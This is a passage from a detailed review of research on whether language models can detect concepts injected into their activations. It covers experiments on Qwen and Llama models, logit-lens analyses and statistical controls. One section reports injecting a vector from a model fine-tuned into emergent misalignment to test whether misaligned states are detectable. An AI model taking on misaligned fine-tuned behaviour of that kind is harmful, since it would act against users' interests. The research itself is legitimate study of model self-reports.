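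vgel thinks of a model as an ecosystem of circuits that share the same weights. Some push down every claim of introspection, others push such claims up, and a few may promote "yes" only when there really is an injection. On this view, the small shift is the trace of an accurate circuit that the others outvote. With three co-authors, vgel tested the idea more widely in *Latent Introspection*, which appeared in February 2026 and reached its third version in November. With a better prompt, the average probability of "yes" after an injection rises to 39.9%, and the model's late layers contain information about which concept the researchers injected.

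### Injection through the key-value cache

To make a vector for "cat", vgel gives the model two requests, "Please talk about cat" and "Please talk about anything", each followed by the same opening of a reply. Many different openings yield many pairs of activations. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in which data vary, then picks out the direction that accounts for most of the difference within the pairs. The experiment itself has four steps:

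1. While the model processes the first user message and a scripted reply consisting only of "{ }", vgel adds the vector at strength 20 to every layer from 21 to 42. The model has 64 layers.
2. The model stores keys and values for these tokens in its cache, and many of them now reflect the altered activations.
3. vgel removes the vector, then adds the question and the beginning of an answer, "The answer is".
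4. vgel reads off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word and compares them with a run that had no injection.

The strength of 20 isn't comparable with the 2 or 4 that worked in Claude, because the Qwen vectors come from a different method and go into 22 layers instead of one. At this strength Qwen still writes coherent text. When vgel left the vector on and asked Qwen what it was thinking about, it praised cats as "adorable and intelligent creatures".

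Both runs contain the same text, so any difference in the answer must come through the cache. The model has written no steered words from which it could infer the injection, and the vector cannot directly promote "yes" or "cat" while the model answers. The model also cannot reason in writing, since vgel measures only one word.

Other explanations remain possible. Disturbing the cache might make the model more likely to answer "yes" in general, or the model might detect something odd about the earlier text without identifying what it is. It might also read the injected concept from the cache as if it were part of the conversation.

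vgel chose layers 21 to 42 somewhat arbitrarily and later searched for the range that most increased "yes" for the cat vector. With layers 18 to 33 and a longer prompt, the probability reached 89.5% for "cat" and 73.0% for "bread", which had played no part in the search. The answers to control questions did not change. Oddly, the vectors at these layers no longer made the model talk about cats or bread when vgel asked what it was thinking about. The injection that was easiest to detect had therefore largely lost its normal steering effect, which vgel could not explain.

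### What an explanatory document adds

The longer prompt contains a document that begins by telling the model it may have heard that it can't introspect, "but this is incorrect". The document then explains how information travels through a transformer's layers and cache, and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper on Claude. With this prompt, vgel got the 53% for "cat" that came up in the dispute over logits.

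The document might work by informing the model, by making it more willing to claim introspection, or by being long, since vgel injects the concept at every token of the first message and a longer document adds more injected tokens. To separate these effects, vgel replaced the document with the same number of tokens of lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. In another version, vgel kept the document but falsely told the model that the injection covered only the space between the brackets of the scripted reply. The last column below shows vgel's probabilities for "cat" converted to shifts in the yes–no logit gap.

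| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.3 |
| With the document | 0.757% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| With the document, wrong location | 3.296% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| With filler text | 0.020% | 4.2% | 5.4 |

vgel concludes that length alone does not explain the document's effect, since filler text got the model only to 4.2%. That is true of the probabilities, but in logits the filler text increased the effect of the injection at least as much as the document did. The main difference is the starting point. With the filler, the model begins at 0.02% and ends up short of "yes", while with the document it begins at 0.76% and the same push takes it past the halfway mark. For this concept at least, the document seems to make the model readier to say "yes", and much of the larger response to the injection may come from having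 more injected tokens.

vgel takes the drop with the wrong location as further evidence of introspection, because the injection was the same and only the accuracy of the description had changed. But this is one change of wording for one concept, and later results with other wordings point the other way.

*Latent Introspection* repeats the test with nine concepts: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. The average probability of "yes" rises from 0.2% to 0.3% with the plain prompt, and from 0.8% to 39.9% with the document, a shift of 4.4 logits. The last figure was 39.2% in the paper's first version, so the revisions barely changed the main result. However, vgel and colleagues chose the nine concepts from a longer list partly because the model detected them well, so the rate for ordinary words would probably be lower.

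### Twenty-four prompts

The latest version of the paper combines four descriptions of the experiment with six choices of document.

| Description | What the researchers tell the model | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | They inject thoughts into its activations | Does it detect an injected thought? |
| False | They have fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept | Does it detect the fine-tuning? |
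| Vague | They make a concept "more salient" by some undisclosed means | Does some concept seem particularly salient? |
| Poetic | Concepts sometimes echo through processing | Is anything echoing? |

The model reads one of five documents or none. The documents are the one arguing for introspection, the filler text, a poetic text about salience, a cheerful one about balcony gardening, and a history of introspection in human psychology. The injection works the same way in all six cases.

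The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the probability of a correct answer with and without an injection:

accuracy = ½ [P(yes | injection) + P(no | no injection)]

If the injection doesn't affect a model's answers, the model scores 50%, no matter how often it outputs "yes". With the accurate description and the document about introspection, the score is (39.9% + 99.2%) / 2, or about 70%.

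That is the best result for the accurate description. The worst is 42%, meaning the injection made "yes" 16 points less likely. The vague description does much better, scoring from 68% to 84%, and the best combination is the vague question with meaningless filler text. Even without any document, an injection makes the model 36.2 points more likely to say that some concept seems salient, compared with a shift of about 0.1 points for the accurate question.

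*Latent Introspection* offers two possible reasons. Mentioning injected thoughts and neural activity may trigger a trained habit of denying inner states, which the vague question avoids and only a persuasive document can overcome. Alternatively, the model may represent what is currently prominent more naturally than changes someone made to its activations, because its training text contains few examples of such changes.

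The vague question is also an easier test. An injected concept is presumably salient to the model, so the model can correctly answer "yes" without noticing anything unusual, as the paper acknowledges. The 84% score is therefore weaker evidence of detection than the 70% score.

### Control questions and random noise

vgel's post used only control questions whose answer is clearly "no". The paper keeps 16 of these and adds three other kinds: 8 questions whose answer is clearly "yes", 6 with no agreed answer, such as whether a calzone is a pizza, and the 4 confusing ones.

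With the accurate description, the clear questions of both kinds moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, though such a small change can correspond to a shift of several logits. The confusing questions moved by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions they moved more than the question about injected thoughts, but not with the document about introspection. The case for detection with the accurate description therefore depends heavily on that one document.

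The additional controls also overturned one of vgel's earlier conclusions. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. vgel had made a vector from the difference between Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and such a fine-tuned version, and injected it like a concept vector. In another test, the fine-tuned model processed the first turn, and the original model continued from its cache. With the document, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.76% to 5.3% and 6.0%, respectively, but hardly changed on questions whose answer is clearly "no". vgel concluded that the model could detect the misaligned states. Averaged over the prompts in the paper, however, the probability changed by 16.6 and 11.9 points on questions with no agreed answer, and by only 2.0 and 0.8 points on questions about introspection. vgel's group no longer interprets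 the result as detection.

Another control replaces each concept vector with random noise of the same length. Over 16 of the prompts, noise raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for the concepts. The one large exception was the vague question with the poetic text, where noise added 10.9 points and the concepts 45.1. A vector's length therefore doesn't determine the answer by itself. But a random direction may have little effect on later layers, so a concept vector of equal length could still disturb the model more. This control can't fully separate a response to the concept from a response to a stronger disturbance.

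### A signal that fades before the output

vgel's group also looked for the "yes" inside the model with the logit lens. The lens takes the output matrix, which normally turns only the final vector into logits, and applies it to earlier layers:

logits at layer ℓ = W h

where h is the residual stream after layer ℓ and W is the output matrix. The result suggests what the model would answer if it stopped there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that the method assumes that middle layers already use the format of the output. It also shows only correlations, so a word that appears in the lens need not influence the answer.

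In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, hardly any "yes" appears until about layer 46, a few layers after the injection ends. It then grows, peaks around layers 60 to 62, and drops sharply in the last two layers. vgel and colleagues report that detection accuracy at the peak approaches 100% with the best prompts. They infer that sampled answers can badly understate what a model represents, and that the 20% success rate in Claude may be a lower bound. That is possible, but results from Qwen's layers are not evidence about Claude's layers.

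The paper gives three possible causes of the fading and tests none of them. Post-training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, claims of introspection may have been unlikely in its pretraining text, or the model may answer "no" by default when a question is unfamiliar. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces a default "no" to a circuit in Gemma 3 27B, and Qwen may have a similar one.

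The last two layers reduce "yes" in every case, so they suppress false reports as well as accurate ones. In the layers before these, vgel's plots show two rises in "yes". The first, in layers 46 to 52, appears only with a strong injection and the long prompt. The second, from layer 52 to about 62, also appears, though smaller, without any injection.

The fading also occurs without injections. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes tests on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had acquired a behavioural quirk in training. Words related to the quirk appeared in the logit lens but weakened before the last layers, and the model did not report the quirk. When the researchers added a small trained component that helps models describe their learned behaviour, the signal lasted to the top layer and the model could report the quirk.

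### Picking the concept from a list

The model failed to name the injected concept in an open-ended test. vgel began the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought, then checked the logit lens for the injected word, "cat". Its probability never rose above about 0.5%. Words that the prompt itself suggests, such as "inject", "concept" and "thought", gained the most.

vgel's group therefore gives the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection", shuffled for every trial, and asks which concept they injected. The model has to answer with the digit next to the concept, so a leftover tendency to say "truth" would not help. They read the probabilities of the digits through the logit lens, usually at layer 62, before the signal fades. They then drop the "no injection" option and rescale the rest, so the test measures how well the model tells the concepts apart,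 regardless of how much probability it gave to "no injection".

They score the result by mutual information, which measures how much the model's choices reveal about the injected concept:

MI = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that the researchers injected concept i and the model chose concept j, and the sum runs over all pairs. If the choices are unrelated to the injections, the score is 0. Perfect choices among nine equally likely concepts would score log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. A model that could only identify which of three groups of three concepts contained the injected one would score log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

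The highest score was 1.66 bits, 52% of the maximum, for the poetic question with the text on human psychology. The lowest of the 24 was 0.52. With the accurate description, the document about introspection raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. In that last condition, the model did very unevenly on the nine concepts:

| Injected concept | Probability of choosing it when injected | Average probability of choosing it |
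|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The average accuracy is about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. But the model chooses "programming" or "truth" three times out of four, whatever the researchers inject, and those two concepts account for most of the successes. On the other seven, the average is about 10%. The answers for those seven still contain some information, since the model is about eight times as likely to choose "love" when love is injected as it is on average. It essentially never identifies cats or bread.

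vgel and colleagues consider these results stronger evidence than the control questions, and they do rule out a pure yes-bias. A mere push toward "yes", or a general loss of confidence, could not lead the model to the right digit in a shuffled list. A bare sense that something is wrong couldn't do so either.

### Persistence without recognition

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, accept that the injected concept leaves information in the cache and call this striking. But they object that the effects "may persist without being meta-cognitively recognized".

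If an ordinary conversation began with an essay about truth, the cache would contain a representation of truth, and the model could easily pick "truth" from a list. Nobody would call that introspection, even though the model would be using its cache. An injection may leave a similar trace in the cache. When asked which concept the researcher injected, the model could then choose whichever one seems most active in the earlier text, without recognising that anyone had changed its activations.

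*Latent Introspection* accepts this limit. Its latest version claims only "concept-specific intervention reporting", in which the injected representation persists and later layers use it to produce an answer. The paper still calls this introspection because the report depends on internal states and the transcript contains no clue to the concept. It doesn't claim that the model monitors its own states, and it acknowledges that a general sense of something unusual, combined with the persisting representation, could produce both the "yes" answers and the correct choices.

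A link between detection and identification would count somewhat against such a combination. Across the 24 prompts, the probability of "yes" after an injection correlates with mutual information at 0.68, which vgel's group considers a hint that both tasks use the same ability. However, this probability does not account for false positives, so a prompt that makes the model always say "yes" would score 100% without any detection. Balanced accuracy is at chance on the prompts with the most mutual information, so the model can carry a lot of information about a concept while being unable to tell whether there was an injection.

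The reverse also happens. The "cat" vector was the one that made vgel's model say "yes" most of the time, yet the model could almost never pick cats from the list. Together, these cases make it more likely that the model relies on two loosely connected processes than that it recognises an injected thought in a single act.

### Two larger models

vgel's group ran a smaller version of the experiment, with three repetitions instead of ten, on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They injected at layers 26 to 53 of 80, with a strength of 2.5 for Llama and 10 for Qwen. The late fading appeared in both models, but the effects of the prompts changed completely.

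| Accurate description | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a document | about 50% | 75.2% | 55% |
| Accuracy with the document about introspection | about 70% | 37.9% | 88.6% |
| Highest mutual information with any of the 24 prompts | 1.66 bits | 0.92 bits | 1.19 bits |

Even without encouragement in the prompt, an injection made Llama 50.5 points more likely to say "yes" when asked about it, while its answers to control questions hardly changed. The document that helped the smaller Qwen model ruined this result because it led Llama to claim an injection 97% of the time when there was none. Llama's accuracy of 37.9% with the document implies that it claimed an injection about 73% of the time when there was one. An injection thus raised the rate of "yes" answers when that rate was low and lowered it when it was high, as a loss of confidence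 would. Since answers to the control questions hardly changed, any such loss would have to be limited to this kind of question.

In Qwen2.5-72B, almost any document helped. With the accurate description, accuracy was between 79% and 94% for all five documents, including the gardening text, so the argument for introspection can't explain the improvement. The highest score, 96.6%, came from the poetic text with the false description, in which the researchers asked whether the model detected fine-tuning. They counted "yes" as correct after an injection, although nobody had fine-tuned the model. The model evidently responded to the injection, but it answered "yes" to a false description of what had happened.

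Neither larger model showed a significant correlation between saying "yes" and identifying concepts (0.23 for Llama and 0.19 for Qwen), so the 0.68 correlation may be specific to the smaller model.

The result for Qwen2.5-72B also seems to conflict with *Can LLMs Introspect?*, in which the same model almost never reported an injection. That study injected the concept only at the words "Trial 1: What do you detect?", whereas vgel's group injected it throughout the first turn, including the document. Without a document, vgel's group also found only weak detection. The number of injected tokens could explain much of the difference between the studies, and it might also explain the effect of the filler text in the 32-billion-parameter model. However, neither group varied the number of injected tokens separately from the wording.

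## The largest open models: Qwen3-235B and two conflicting results on Llama 3.1 405B

Most of the open models tested so far have 72 billion parameters or fewer, so their weak or ambiguous results might only reflect their size. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, ran Lindsey's protocol on two much larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often reported an injected thought when there was one and never did in a control trial, but they seldom named the right concept. Another study of the same Llama model, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, found no success in 400 trials. The two studies injected at different depths in Llama, and their seemingly contradictory results roughly agree where those depths overlap.

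### Detection rates across 821 concepts

Lederman and Mahowald started from code that Neev Parikh had released in November 2025 as an open-source replication of the Claude experiments. They followed Parikh's method for making concept vectors and, for Qwen, Parikh's injection strengths. They took the prompt and the timing of the injection from Lindsey. They also added 771 common nouns, from "ability" to "youth", to Lindsey's 50 words. The added nouns vary in frequency and concreteness.

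They injected every concept into Qwen once at each combination of 15 depths and 5 strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials, with Qwen's written reasoning switched off. The main Llama results come from 26,272 trials at 8 depths and strengths 7 to 10. They also tried strengths 3 to 6, where less than 25% of Llama's replies contained a claim of detection even at the best depth, and strength 11, where hardly any replies made sense.

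Lederman and Mahowald label the injection depths L20 to L90. These labels are probably percentages of the network's depth, although the paper calls them layers. They describe L25 to L35 as 25% to 35% of the depth, and they use the same labels for Qwen, which has 94 layers, and Llama, which has 126. If L35 instead meant Qwen's 35th layer, it would be at 37% of the depth.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
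|---|---|---|
| Highest rate of claimed detection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Highest rate of correct naming | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Claims of detection without an injection | 0% | 0% |

The rates of correct naming look fairly close to Claude's 20%, but they exclude incoherent replies, which Lindsey counted as failures. Suppose a model gives 400 coherent replies in 1,000 trials and names the right concept in 52 of them. Lederman and Mahowald would report 13%, and Lindsey about 5%. Lederman and Mahowald kept any strength at which at least 5% of replies were coherent at every depth, so the difference could be large, especially for Llama.

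The grading was also more generous. Lederman and Mahowald told the grader, Claude 3 Haiku, to be "VERY lenient" and to accept anything related in meaning, such as "snow" for "cold". They also counted an answer as correct naming even if the model hadn't first claimed to detect anything. Under the strict criterion, both models would probably score well below Claude.

The zeros in the last row come from only 30 control trials with one model and 50 with the other, so the true false positive rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. Those rates would still be far below the detection rates. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports the result for Qwen3-235B. It reports no false positives with three wordings of the prompt, and a higher detection rate than in the much smaller Gemma 3 27B.

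### Fruit, hands and a cow

To test whether injections make the models more likely to say "yes" to any question, Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's check with 20 unrelated questions, using the ten concepts that each model had detected best. Without an injection, Qwen answered "no" to 18 of them. With an injection, it answered "yes" in less than 3% of trials for each of those 18 except "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", which reached 22.7%. Llama answered "no" to 19 questions without an injection. With an injection, the only one of those it answered "yes" to in more than 1% of trials was whether snakes have eyelids, at 11.2%.

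Without an injection, Qwen had answered "yes" to the other two questions. With one, it answered "yes" 54.0% and 51.5% of the time, which doesn't look like a push toward "yes". But Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection, so Qwen may have been about equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" from the start.

Counting answers can hide large changes in the logits, so they also used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each layer. On unrelated questions, injection left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at or below its normal level in most layers. On the question about injected thoughts, the ratio rose far above normal in the middle layers, even in trials where the model answered "no". It then fell in the last layers, much as it did in the smaller Qwen model that vgel's group tested. The size of the rise is unclear because the main text gives a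 factor of 10 to 1,000 and an appendix gives a million to a trillion.

These logit results are better evidence than the counts. A general push toward "yes" should have raised the ratio on the unrelated questions too, and so should a loss of confidence, since the models start with a firm "no". Sridharan's data in *Introspection or entropy?* support the same conclusion for Qwen-235B, one of four models in which shifts on the detection question were only weakly correlated with shifts on factual questions. The correlation was strong in most of the other models.

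However, a question about snakes, unlike the detection question, doesn't follow a researcher's announcement that strange things may happen to the model. Lederman and Mahowald therefore designed controls that keep this setup and change only the claim. In one group, they told the model that half of the trials would involve some experience, such as having hands, feeling a touch, seeing mental images or seeing the user's face, and then asked whether it was having that experience. Injection made the model somewhat more likely to say yes, but less likely than it was to report an injected thought.

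In another control, they gave Qwen the usual explanation of the experiment and then asked, "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" Qwen always said "no" without an injection. With an injection, it said "yes" most often at L30, but in no more than 12% to 16% of replies. Detection rates at comparable settings were 30% to 60%.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that steering makes the model more open to odd claims, but that this doesn't account for all the reports of injected thoughts. They are probably right, but their comparison has the same weakness that Sridharan found in Lindsey's control. Before steering, a model is presumably more confident in answering "no" about having hands, or about the cow, than about an injected thought. The logit measurements would settle this, but they report them only for the unrelated questions, not for those that keep the injection setup.

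### Reports about another model

In the most damaging control, Qwen or Llama reads a transcript in which a researcher explains the injection experiment to a second AI, which replies only "Ok." The steered model then has to say whether the researcher injected a thought into the second AI. The transcript contains no evidence either way. Neither model ever said "yes" without steering, but both often did when steered. In Qwen, these reports became much more common from L65 to L75, and at the highest steering strengths Qwen reported an injected thought in the other model more often than in itself.

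At those depths, a claim of detection is therefore poor evidence that Qwen has noticed anything about its own state. Qwen's rate of correct naming also peaked at L70, close to where Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey didn't ask Claude about another model, so the Claude result may have the same problem.

At shallower depths, Qwen distinguished the two cases much better. At L25 and strength 6, it claimed detection in itself 51 percentage points more often than in the other model. Llama's largest gap was 15 points, at L40 and strength 7.

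In the first version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that the models have direct access to their internal states. They compared two ways to tell that you are drunk, seeing the world spin and feeling drunk. A steered model might use something like the first method. If the injection makes it expect text about volcanoes, a prompt that never mentions volcanoes looks odd, and the model can infer that someone has tampered with it. But the other model's transcript should look just as odd, so this inference can't explain why the model reports more injections in itself. Lederman and Mahowald attributed the difference to something like the second method.

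They have since lost confidence in this reading, because the prompt about the other model is also much longer. When they showed Qwen the same transcript but described it as a conversation with "yourself", detection at the early depths was about as low as for the other model. Prompt length therefore seems to explain most or all of the gap.

Detection was also low when one version of the long prompt asked Qwen whether it detected an injected thought now, based on its "current internals". This complicates the comparison between self and other. It also raises doubt about how reliable Qwen's detection is, since a model that can reliably tell when someone is altering its activations should still be able to do so when its prompt contains a transcript.

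Lederman and Mahowald also shortened the prompt about the other model. They told Qwen that the researcher would inject thoughts into a separate participant called "Chat", and asked whether it detected any there. Qwen said "yes" far more often than with the long transcript, but in many cases significantly less often than about itself. The remaining gap is some evidence for direct access, but they give it little weight because the results depend so much on wording and because the model does not normally see a participant with that role. The revised paper, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, suggests that at many depths the reports reflect a bias toward "yes" for claims in this format.

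The evidence for detection is now strongest for Qwen at early depths with the original short prompt. Llama has a smaller gap between itself and the other model, and the follow-up tests with long first-person prompts, the "Chat" participant and the cow all used Qwen.

### Detection without the concept

The revised title refers to the part of their argument that Lederman and Mahowald still defend, which is that detection is content-agnostic. On this view, a model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and when it names the right concept, it does so because steering makes it mention that concept anyway.

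The wrong guesses are repetitive. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, and one of the two words that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 gave most often on trials without an injection. It seems to be something like a default word for Qwen. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen to "Name a word" without any injection, the probability of "apple" was 97%. For Llama it was only 0.01%, so why Llama guessed "apple" so often remains unexplained.

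Qwen's wrong guesses other than apples also tend to be concrete and pleasant. They average 4.06 on a concreteness scale from 1 to 5, while the concepts Lederman and Mahowald injected average 3.70.

They argue that if the detection mechanism were sensitive to content, the wrong guesses should be related to the injected concepts. Their grading weakens this argument because the grader accepted related concepts as correct, so the guesses it marked as wrong were unrelated almost by definition. The low rate of correct naming is better evidence that the mechanism is insensitive to content. Even with related concepts counted as correct, the rate did not exceed 13.9% at any depth.

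Another experiment replaced the model's scripted "Ok" with the injected concept, so that a model steered toward blood appeared to have answered the researcher's explanation with "Blood." Without steering, neither model took this as a sign that a concept had been injected into it. When the same exchange was presented as another model's transcript, Qwen reasonably suspected an injection 58% of the time and Llama 29%. Steering lowered Qwen's rate to as little as 34%, presumably because "Blood." seems a fairly normal thing to say to a model steered toward blood. A general push toward "yes" would have raised the rate.

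With both steering and the scripted word, correct naming improved more than detection:

| | Detection rises by | Correct naming, best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 11 to 17 points | 10.5% → 30.9% (L65) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 to 13 points | 4.5% → 17.1% (L50) |

Naming roughly tripled or quadrupled, which suggests that the model gets the concept from the text when it can. The difference from detection is modest in percentage points, though, and we would expect a model to name a word more easily after seeing it. The experiment shows that detection and naming can use different information, but naming may still sometimes use the model's internal state.

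Detection and correct naming separated most clearly when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. They tested this on Qwen at strength 6 and every depth. Detection hardly changed, but correct naming fell sharply, especially in the middle and late layers, where it had been most common. Most correct names at those depths therefore depended on steering during the reply, as Sridharan had also proposed.

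This also answers part of vgel's objection to Sridharan's experiment, since Qwen claims detection even without steering during the reply. But unlike in vgel's method, the injection is still applied during the question, so it could directly make "yes" more likely as the first word of the reply.

Correct names also appeared later than wrong ones. In extra trials with Qwen at L20 to L35, "apple" and other wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came after about 15 words at L20 and 43 words at L35. A plausible explanation is that Qwen usually gives its default guess early, and names the right concept only if it keeps writing long enough for the steering to show in its words. Lederman and Mahowald tested 6,568 combinations of concept, depth and strength several times each, and Qwen named the concept correctly every time for only nine.

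Sridharan's test with mismatched concepts, which included Qwen-235B, is consistent with this account. The list experiment by vgel's group fits it less well, because some information about the concept persisted in the smaller Qwen model after the injection stopped. Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that Qwen3-235B makes little use of any such information in open-ended replies.

They compare their account with Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 view of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds but make up an explanation for it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* asks what the noticing consists of. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would often be right, and its reports would have the right cause, but it wouldn't represent its own state as a state. If detection in Qwen carries no information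 about the concept, it may be closer to what this program does than to recognising a thought.

### No successes on Llama 3.1 405B

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026) reports that the largest open Llama model never met the strict criterion in 400 injection trials and gave no false positives in 80 control trials. The author, an independent researcher, had expected a weaker version of the Claude result.

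The author tested two concepts, "love" and writing in all capitals, with two prompts, one of which reconstructs Lindsey's. The main injections were at layer 84 of 126, two-thirds of the way through the model, to match the depth that worked best in Claude. The injection strengths were 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18, with 20 trials for each combination of concept, prompt and strength. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies.

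At low strengths, Llama wrote coherent text in which the concept didn't appear. At high strengths, it mentioned the concept but stopped making sense. With the all-capitals vector, one reply began normally and then turned into a long string of "caps caps caps". The change from coherent to incoherent text came at a strength of about 11 for that vector and at a lower strength for "love". The author tested more closely spaced strengths to find a usable range in between, and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100, but found no strict successes.

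### How the two Llama results fit together

The studies differ in almost every respect except the model and the basic prompt:

| | Study with 821 concepts | Null result |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 821 nouns | "Love" and all capitals |
| Main injection trials | 26,272 | 400 |
| Depth of injection | L20 to L90 | Layer 84, then 70, 90 and 100 |
| Strengths in the main results | 7 to 10 | 5, 10, 12, 15, 18 |
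| Incoherent replies | Left out | Count as failures |
| Judge | Claude 3 Haiku, told to be lenient | Claude Sonnet 4.6, strict criterion |
| Best rate of correct naming | 12.9% | 0% |

The difference in injection depth probably matters most. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama named concepts best at L30, and that the gap between reports about itself and about the other model was largest at L40 to L50. If these labels are percentages of depth, they correspond to layers 38 and 50 to 63. If they are layer numbers, the injections were even earlier. In both cases, the null study's earliest injection, at layer 70, was later than these.

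The larger study also found very little in the range of depths both studies covered. At L70, Llama claimed detection in only 4.3% of coherent replies. L70 could mean layer 70, which the null study tested, or 70% depth, which is layer 88 and lies between two layers it tested, so the comparison holds under either reading. The rate of strict successes at that depth must be lower than 4.3%, because a strict success also requires the right name and incoherent replies count as failures.

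The injection strengths may have further reduced the null study's chance of success. Strengths aren't strictly comparable between studies, because they multiply vectors that may differ in length, but Llama's replies became incoherent at around 11 in both. If the scales are similar, 240 of the 400 trials, those at strengths 12, 15 and 18, used injections too strong to produce a coherent answer. The injections at 5 were in the range where Lederman and Mahowald found little detection at any depth. That leaves the 80 trials at strength 10 and the finer search around the point where replies became incoherent.

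With no successes in 400 trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/400, or 0.75%. This is a fairly tight limit on the average over the study's conditions, but the rate in the best condition is much less certain. For the 80 trials at strength 10, the limit is about 3.7%. If the true strict rate there were 1%, all 80 trials would fail about 45% of the time. The result is therefore what one would expect if Llama at this depth behaved as it did in the larger study.

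Both limits also apply only to "love" and all capitals, and more trials with those two concepts can't show how Llama would do with others. Suppose a fifth of all concepts work reliably in Llama and the rest never do. Two randomly chosen concepts would then have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of both failing in every trial. If 12.9% of concepts worked, matching the best rate from the larger study, the chance would be 76%.

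If success instead varies from trial to trial and every concept works a fifth of the time, 80 failures in a row would be practically impossible. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Qwen rarely named a concept correctly in every repetition, which counts against the all-or-nothing picture, but Lindsey found that Claude failed to detect some concepts at strengths where it detected others. The null result is therefore stronger than the 64% alone suggests, but only for the depths and strengths tested.

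The author chose these two concepts because they had worked in Claude. The all-capitals concept is the hand-picked opening example in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Neither concept is among the 50 words used to measure the 20% success rate or the 821 in the larger study, so the two Llama studies have no concept in common. A concept that works in one model may also fail in another. The ten concepts that Qwen detected best, which include "effect" and "editor", don't overlap with Llama's ten, which include "forest" and "genius".

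The author also mentions that the injection software and the precision of the weights differed from those in Lindsey's experiment. To fit Llama onto rented hardware, the author stored each parameter in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. The author can't rule out that this coarser rounding may have disturbed the residual stream enough to prevent detection. But the choice of depth already accounts for much of the disagreement. The other study also found little at the depth where Llama failed, so lower precision isn't needed to explain the failure.

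A strict success also requires both detection and naming. Lederman and Mahowald's main finding is that detection often happens without naming, so zero strict successes is compatible with some detection. The write-up of the null result also makes this point, and doesn't claim that Llama has no internal signal.

A better test of the disagreement would inject many of the 821 concepts about a third of the way through Llama's layers, at strengths 7 to 10, and apply the strict criterion to every reply, including the incoherent ones. The success rate would probably be above zero but below 12.9%.

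### Does the effect come from Anthropic's post-training?

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* considers three explanations for the Claude result: that introspection emerges in post-trained models in general once they are large enough, that it comes from Anthropic's training methods, or that it is specific to the most capable Claude models. The author thinks the null result falsifies the first and tentatively favours a combination of the other two. The author suspects that the assistant character Anthropic trains into Claude lets it stay coherent under an injection that makes Llama incoherent.

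The evidence doesn't support such a specific conclusion. Llama differs from Claude Opus in pretraining data and probably architecture, as well as in post-training, and Anthropic doesn't disclose Opus's size. A failure in Llama can't show which difference is responsible. It also can't show that Llama lacks a usable range of strengths, because the experiment didn't cover the first half of the model, where Lederman and Mahowald found coherent replies that named the right concept.

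Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba trained, is another problem for the idea. At its best depth, about half of its coherent replies contain a claim of detection, and the control trials produced no false positives. If such a result counts as detection in Claude, it should also count in Qwen. But if the controls with the cow and the other model make the Qwen result doubtful, we can't assume that Claude would pass them.

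Anthropic's post-training could still explain why Claude meets the strict criterion more often. As the author suggests, Claude may be better at staying coherent during an injection, or more likely to report what it detects. But the older Claude models also went through Anthropic's post-training, and most did much worse than Opus 4 and 4.1, so that training isn't enough by itself.

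## What post-training contributes: Gemma 3 27B, OLMo and models taught to report injections

Some developers of open models publish the same model before and after each stage of training. This lets researchers isolate the effect of post-training, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* couldn't do by comparing Claude versions. Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues used such models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They posted the paper in March 2026 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML that year. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lindsey was one of two Anthropic advisers, but anyone can download the models. Most of the experiments use Google's Gemma 3 27B.

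### Detection in Gemma 3 27B

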